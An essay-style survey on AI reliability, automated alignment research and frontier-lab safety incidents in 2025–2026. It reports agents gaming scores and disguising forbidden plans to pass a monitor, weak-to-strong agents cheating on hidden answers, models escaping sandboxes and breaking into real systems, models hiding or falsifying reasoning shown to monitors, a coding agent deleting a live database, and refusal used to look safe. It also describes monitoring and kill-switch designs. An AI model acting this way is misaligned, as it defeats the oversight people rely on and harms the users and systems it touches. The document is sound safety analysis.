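AI systems are also getting better at work that is hard to check. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests. It now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". That is a big change for one year, but "borderline" work is still far from what people could accept without reading it closely. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade every result, they may disagree, and they can't grade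 thousands of them.

### What benchmarks miss about rare failures

The Princeton team ran each agent 130 times on τ-bench under normal conditions, five times on each of 26 tasks. If an agent made no disastrous mistakes in 130 independent runs, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With GAIA's 825 runs, the limit would be about 0.4%. Repeated runs of the same task are not really independent, so the true limits are higher.

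These limits are far above what engineers accept in dangerous industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite an international standard whose strictest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 cases. If an airline's agent handled a million requests a day and made a disastrous mistake in one out of 10,000, it would make 100 such mistakes a day. A test of 130 runs would miss the problem 99% of the time. Such mistakes also happen outside the laboratory. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a customer's live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm.

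Developers can test software agents far more often than cars, so they could in principle do the 300,000 faultless runs needed to show a failure rate below one in 100,000. But a person or a model has to judge every run. The Princeton team used a language model to look for broken rules. If such a judge wrongly reported a disaster once in 1,000 runs, it would produce about 300 false alarms, and people would have to check each one. If it also missed some real disasters, no number of runs would be enough to show that the failure rate was that low.

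Mistakes in the test cause a similar problem. Because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, a perfect agent could have failed almost half the time. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% time horizon partly because broken tasks could distort the result. Measuring one would also take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

Even a rare success matters when assessing the risk of a takeover. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, and failing all six is still compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. A handful of failed attempts to escape from a secure computer would therefore be weak evidence that a model couldn't do it, particularly if many copies could try. Longer and harder tasks would give stronger evidence, but METR is running short of them. With the tasks it had in June, it could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities. It relied partly on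 the general trend and on information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

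## Experiments on whether error-prone AI can speed up safety research

An AI that can't reliably run a research project for several weeks might still speed up safety research, as long as people can tell its good results from its bad ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measured quantity improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to judge the work by thinking hard about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record in this kind of research much weaker than in the other two.

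Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, because people can check it, and then using huge numbers of automated experimenters to make conceptual alignment research easier to judge. These experimenters could test whether AI helpers make people better at spotting bad arguments. They could also study how AI that behaves well on checkable tasks behaves on other tasks, and look for signs of scheming. The goal is AI that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

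Companies have strong reasons to help find ways to judge AI's work, since work that nobody can judge is hard to automate and sell in any field. But Carlsmith notes that much of AI development is "number-go-up" work, where progress is easy to measure, and companies might automate it long before they can judge conceptual research. By the time they can, there might be little time left for alignment.

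### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI can do the checkable part of safety research. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models.

For each behaviour, four AI "librarians" first surveyed the published methods. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose an idea and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it, and the agent started again. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical behaviour.

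The program scored each method on three to five public benchmarks per behaviour. For each benchmark, it calculated how much training had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these results, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 34%, and failing to improve on any one of them gives zero. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

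For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The table shows the share of the gap that the best methods closed. The human column does not account for the check for damage to other abilities, which some of the human methods failed.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Agents | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
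| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says things it "knows" are false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
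| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

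The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $130 in AI fees over that time, while a researcher who used the full eight hours allowed per idea cost $1,200.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could test and revise their ideas repeatedly. The scoring rule is especially hard on a first attempt, because failing to improve on one benchmark cancels the gains on the others. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. A fairer test would have given the researchers the same computing power and time to iterate.

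However, the agents didn't seem to need human ideas. In 30 further runs that started from one of the researchers' proposals, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

### Whether the improvements were real

The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had not aimed at. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and the AI then rated the worst thing the model did from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

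But agents aiming at the wrong score could achieve very little. When a team of agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Experiments on jailbreaks gave a similar result. People could detect these failures only because they had other benchmarks on which to test the methods.

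Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. In the deception audits, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. In the prompt-injection audits, the winning method did slightly better than the middle one. The lack of a larger gain might mean that the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful, or that such small models could not get much safer. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each behaviour, too few to tell.

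Ability to follow instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These declines passed the check because the test was too small for drops of that size to count as clear damage. The revised version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more modest title and says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

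An AI can also look safe by refusing to help. In a week-long run on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring version closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner (48 overall, against 22), but the researchers excluded it under a rule they had written in advance, because it refused too many harmless requests. Without that rule, they would have ended up with a model that scored well on safety but was less useful.

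The agents also tried to game the scoring in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and just one of them reached the top three. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have got further.

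### Helping to align a newer model

The experiment that most resembles the unreliable phase used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, whereas published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

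If this result held more widely, a flawed AI could do much of the routine work of aligning its successor. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65% figure, so the figure probably overstates how well it did. The audit covered ten known problems, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Before the agents could start, people also had to choose the behaviours, pick the benchmarks, and decide which side effects would disqualify a method. For each benchmark they considered in the main study, they read about 25 questions and 25 answers to check that it measured the right thing. An agent can try hundreds of methods once this work is done, but there may be no benchmark for a new or rare failure.

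### The earlier study

Anthropic's researchers had already tried something similar on a single problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from them without copying the mistakes. This resembles the problem people will have if they must supervise AI smarter than themselves.

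The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a strong model that gets 70% after training on the teacher's labels scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

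This apparently near-complete solution was for only one pair of small models and one set of chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers tried only one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, and it brought no clear improvement. They suspect that they implemented it poorly.

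The agents found several ways around the task. On mathematics problems, one ignored the weak teacher and used the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

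A little human direction helped, unlike in the later study. Agents did better when each began with a different vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas. Detailed instructions made them perform worse. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They concluded that designing good tests was replacing having ideas as the main bottleneck for alignment research.

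### How many errors reviewers catch

Without a reliable score, somebody has to read the work to judge it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey of AI-run research, covers controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in research papers, and training the reviewers helped little.

AI reviewers may now do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the errors too easily in the first attempt, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Another group planted errors in papers from eight fields, and its best system found about 72%.

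Combining reviewers helped a lot, but less than it would have if they had made independent mistakes. Given the catch rates of the 11 systems Litvak ranked, independent reviewers would almost certainly have caught every error between them. Instead, they missed seven, all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measurements and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites another example of shared blind spots, a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes.

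In automated safety research, an agent can rerun a method until it gets a lucky score and then report only that score. AI reviewers tend to overlook this kind of omission. Chen and colleagues could catch it because they had a record of every run, but someone who had only the finished paper probably couldn't.

Checking an AI reviewer's comments also takes people's time. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which roughly seven matched planted errors. Litvak didn't check the others, which may have been real flaws, repetitions or false alarms. If a person has to investigate all 51, AI review might save less work than its catch rate suggests.

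These experiments don't show how many errors people would miss in AI-written alignment research. Psychology papers have familiar methods and standards, but a paper about detecting scheming may not. People also designed the planted errors, while training may leave AI with the kinds of errors that people overlook. On the other hand, a research team that can rerun the experiments and question the agent has more evidence than an outside reviewer.

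Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to test safety research more directly, besides hiding errors in a set of papers. Reviewers could judge work in a field they don't know, with and without AI help, to see whether the help brings them closer to an expert's verdict or only makes them more confident. Researchers could also ask agents to forecast groups of related events, to see whether the agents notice when ten pieces of evidence all depend on one assumption.

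Another of their ideas is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments. A second agent would see only those experiments and try to predict the conclusions of the original studies. If it succeeded, people would have much less to read. But if the original studies shared a mistake, the condensed version would probably contain it too.

### More code than finished software

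Programmers have used AI on a large scale for longer than safety researchers have, so their experience may show what happens when output grows faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer, and the share that the company later reversed fell slightly.

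The company kept up partly by letting more pull requests go without human review. Across the company, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold.

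That reversals did not become more common is good news for AI-assisted programming, because obvious faults in the extra code should have led to more of them. But people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it. They notice crashes quickly, while a security hole might go undetected for years. A mistaken argument about how a future AI will behave is like the security hole, but with even fewer chances to find the error, because people don't use the argument every day as they do software.

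AI research itself shows signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to have a human review, although the gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who contributed them. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

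AI tools can also increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, using data on more than 100,000 people. With the most autonomous tools, the number of saved code changes rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. They think the human parts of the process held releases back.

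Suppose, for example, that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else. Releases would then rise by 30%. Even if writing code took no time, they would rise by only 56%. If running experiments is a similar share of safety research, agents that ran them instantly would increase its output by only about half until AI could also help choose questions and judge answers.

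### When nobody has a score

The agents in Anthropic's studies succeeded largely by trying many things and keeping what worked. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts could compensate for a lack of research taste, experienced scientists' sense of which ideas are promising. But this approach works only if something can pick out the good ideas afterwards.

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods, their true quality follows a bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between a method's score and its true quality. The method with the best score will on average be about 2.6 × *r* standard deviations better than a typical one, so if *r* is zero, 150 tries are no better than one. With an excellent score, where *r* is 0.9, the improvement is 2.3 standard deviations. If the only score is a person's opinion and *r* is 0.3, the improvement is 0.8 standard deviations, about what the agent could get from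 four tries with a judge whose *r* was 0.8.

So an agent could be very good at reducing jailbreaks and still be little help in deciding whether that makes a superintelligence safer, because the feedback it gets every half hour is only about jailbreaks.

Wen and colleagues hope that better ways to learn from a weak teacher will eventually help AI do research that nobody can score. That would be a big step in Carlsmith's plan. But they could calculate the 0.97 only because they had the correct answers and kept them from the agents. If they used the same method to train an AI to judge conceptual arguments, they would need another way to check whether it had worked.

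### A better test

One approach is to use questions whose answers the reviewers and agents can't yet see. Some could come from finished but unpublished safety projects. Others could be forecasts, such as whether a particular lie detector will still work, unchanged, on a model due out in six months. Making such a forecast takes the kind of judgement that conceptual research needs, but it can be scored once the outcome is known.

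One group of researchers would answer the questions without AI. Another would have AI agents write the reports, then review them with AI help. Both groups would decide which conclusions to accept, and how confident to be in them, before seeing the answers. The main result would be the number of correct and incorrect conclusions each group accepted per hour of human work. Some reports should contain planted errors, including omissions, to test whether the reviewers were still paying attention.

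Counting accepted conclusions without checking how many are wrong could be very misleading. Suppose that in the same number of hours, people alone accept ten conclusions, one of them wrong, while people with AI accept 30. If each wrong conclusion cancels out a right one, people alone have a net gain of eight. The group with AI does better only if fewer than about 37% of its conclusions are wrong. If 45% are wrong, its net gain is three, even though it appears to be three times as productive.

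The experiment would need about 100 accepted conclusions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 25%. Researchers would also have to repeat it with new models, since a result from one generation of agents might not apply to the next.

If the group with AI accepted many more correct conclusions without accepting a larger share of wrong ones, including on questions unlike anything the agents had trained on, the result would support Carlsmith's plan much more strongly than another benchmark record. But the experiment would only include questions whose answers people could safely obtain within months, and people may have to act on some questions about superintelligence before they can get an answer.

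## How AI companies and safety researchers have used the period so far

AI companies can't wait for such answers, because every few months they have to decide whether to train and release another model. In 2025 and 2026 they made these decisions about systems that did valuable work but still made many mistakes. Those two years are therefore a partial natural experiment on the unreliable phase, even if most of the economy hasn't entered that phase. The experiment has no control group, but it gives some idea of whether the systems' weakness has protected people and how companies respond when something goes wrong.

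### Protection from weakness

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might help cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk at very low but not quite negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the "limited capabilities of Opus 4", one of the models assessed.

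Less than a year later, Anthropic had raised its rating. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the risk "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the August rating. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

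Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also starts from the models' weakness, claiming that they probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing). It then argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

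If the first claim fails, the risk can rise sharply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being badly misaligned, a 2% chance of being able to act on it covertly, and a 40% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a 0.04% chance of catastrophe. If the next model has an 80% chance of having the covert skills and the other two probabilities stay the same, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%, or 40 times as high. To bring the risk back down through alignment alone, the company would have to cut the chance of bad misalignment from 5% to 0.125%.

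The other two numbers would probably also get worse. A more skilful model is better at getting past safeguards, and its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good aims, so a long record of harmless models could give people false comfort. Anthropic says the limitations of its argument include the possibility that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

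The safety that comes from models being too weak to automate AI research is already shrinking. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In June, METR (2026) noted that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

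The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of the two years had carried a 10% chance of one, there would still have been an 81% chance of getting through both. METR's reasons for thinking the risk is low are better evidence, but they apply to particular models and have to be checked again for each new one.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety.

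OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August. The paper gives two reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI's AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

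OpenAI also started monitoring its models much more closely. Until then it had monitored the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. That is a real sacrifice for a company short of chips, but the monitoring provides protection that doesn't depend on the model being weak.

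Despite the new precautions, an internal research model got limited access to the internet on 20 September, 33 days after the announcement. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

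During this second pause the company also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers presumably like, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

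When training resumed, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet entirely, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It also began a campaign to find ways models could escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds start with the order, so a slow or missed detection would still leave the model running.

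So failures led to action within weeks, at considerable cost. This counts against the most pessimistic view of warning shots, at least when the company that suffers the failure is also the one that must act. But the two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, while some people had hoped that a warning shot would gain a couple of years. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year. If OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount, then even with 25 days of complete standstill it would make almost 1.9 years of progress at the old pace in one year.

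These failures also showed misdirected skill, which alarmed OpenAI, rather than the incompetence people usually expect from error-prone AI. A clumsier model would not have found the gap in the filter, and OpenAI might not have known it was there. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies behave near the end of an unreliable phase than during a long one, when most failures are more like deleting a database by mistake.

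### Known faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents that summer were more ambiguous. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly connected the tests to the real internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

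Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment faults: the models reasoned their way towards conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the system cards it publishes with new models. It may have been working on them all along, but knowing about them hadn't been enough to prevent the break-ins. Simply documenting them again in early 2026 would probably have changed little.

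People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later retreated from. Both explanations have some merit. The models would have harmed nobody if the tests had been set up correctly, but people can't safely leave a model unsupervised if it keeps attacking after it sees signs that the target is real.

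Calvin also objects that Anthropic's latest safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility and says the company has made many costly decisions for safety, such as delaying Mythos and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He argues more broadly that a careful company can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. The strategy is coherent, but it gives the company that worries most openly about speed a standing reason not to slow down alone.

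OpenAI's stated commitments have moved in the opposite direction. The company has promised to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper describes full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an "aspirational north star". Neither company has bound itself to stop at a point that outsiders could identify in advance.

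### Models that stay inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version for the people monitoring them.

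Some of Mills's sources think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

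Two dozen anonymous sources are a small and probably unrepresentative share of the staff, since the people most worried have the most reason to talk to a journalist. But other evidence supports some of what they described. In October METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

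If the companies keep their best models to themselves, people outside could misjudge how much of the unreliable phase is left. Customers and most academics would still be using systems that make mistakes and need checking, while the companies' internal systems were already good at evading control. Outside researchers would then be studying the wrong models, for a reason unrelated to how AI is designed. The companies could meanwhile use the hidden models to build better ones, the private use that worried Cotra.

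### Where the effort went

The AI safety field is small compared with the AI industry. McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked on safety full time, around 600 of them on technical research. If each cost $500,000 a year, the whole field would cost $550 million a year. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic alone has deals for $500 billion of computing power, although those presumably run for several years. Safety also made up only about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022, before the period began, according to *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University.

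Headcounts don't show how much of this work will matter for later systems. The companies' statements are mostly about faults that have already appeared. In August OpenAI promised better detection of reward hacking, more honest models and fewer attempts to exploit graders. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten known failures with public benchmarks. Much of this work could help with later systems, since a model that cheats its grader today is doing on a small scale what people fear from a stronger one. This is also the safety work that companies have the most reason to do anyway.

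*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren, Basart and colleagues, offers a way to test for this. They asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They gave dozens of language models ordinary capability tests and combined each model's results into one score, using the single dimension that explained most of the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

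"Safetywashing" found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. More capable models did better on a popular test of truthfulness and on questions about ethics, so a company could train a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less tied to capability. More capable models did worse on a safety measure of weapons knowledge, because they knew more that would be useful for making weapons. Results could also depend on how a property was measured. Among measures of whether a model's confidence is justified, one that also rewards correct answers rose with capability, while one that looks only at calibration hardly did.

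If a safety score rises from 60 to 75 between two generations of models, and the trend in capability alone predicts 73, safety research can be credited with about two of the 15 points. An improvement that correlates strongly with capability has value, since a model that is more truthful because it knows more is still more truthful. But the correlation suggests that the improvement would have come without safety researchers, and that they might do more good on problems that greater capability doesn't affect or makes worse.

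Later work has found signs of some of these problems. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, by their measures, did not simply rise with capability. With GPT-6.1 Astra, a problem grew with capability, because the persistence that made the model more useful also made its unauthorised behaviour harder to accept. Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks more broadly than either of these results does, but the correlations they found among 2024 models may not hold for agents that can recognise a test.

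Researchers also need time to read each other's work. Earlier editions of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). By November 2026 the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 for the 2027 conference. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

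Its experimental rules put some of the burden back on authors. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions still doubled, and would presumably have risen further without these rules. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each would have half as much time per paper.

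STOC papers are mostly proofs, which are among the easiest kinds of research to check. A similar flood of conceptual safety papers would either take up the time of the few people able to judge them or go unread. The demand for a video tests whether a person understands the argument, which a safety team also needs to know before it relies on research written by AI.

### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI's August pause had two causes, so nobody can say whether the company would have stopped for either alone. It also acted under political pressure. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. Any of this might have led to the same decision. It is also impossible to measure how much safety research people would have done if AI had become dangerous in 2026 without first being unreliable.

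The evidence that does exist passes through the companies before it is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, notes that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up work at the company. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason from the point of view of safety, but it means readers must trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

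Since October, six METR staff have also been able to use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and the company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR reviewed the August risk rating under an earlier arrangement, in which its reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and the company could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

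Companies have also published embarrassing facts about themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for its openness on the assumption that it isn't leaving out the worst, which only someone with full access could check.

Even an honest company may not know what its models have done. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its models when it searched about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a fourth from January. That one came to light in August, while staff were gathering records for METR. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts, as its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. A first scan flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about 77 years of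 full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The result is reassuring if Claude judges Claude's behavior accurately, which outsiders can't yet tell. Counts of reported incidents are also hard to interpret because they depend on how widely a company searches, and a company that never searched would report none. Anthropic reported more break-ins in September than in July because it had looked in more places.
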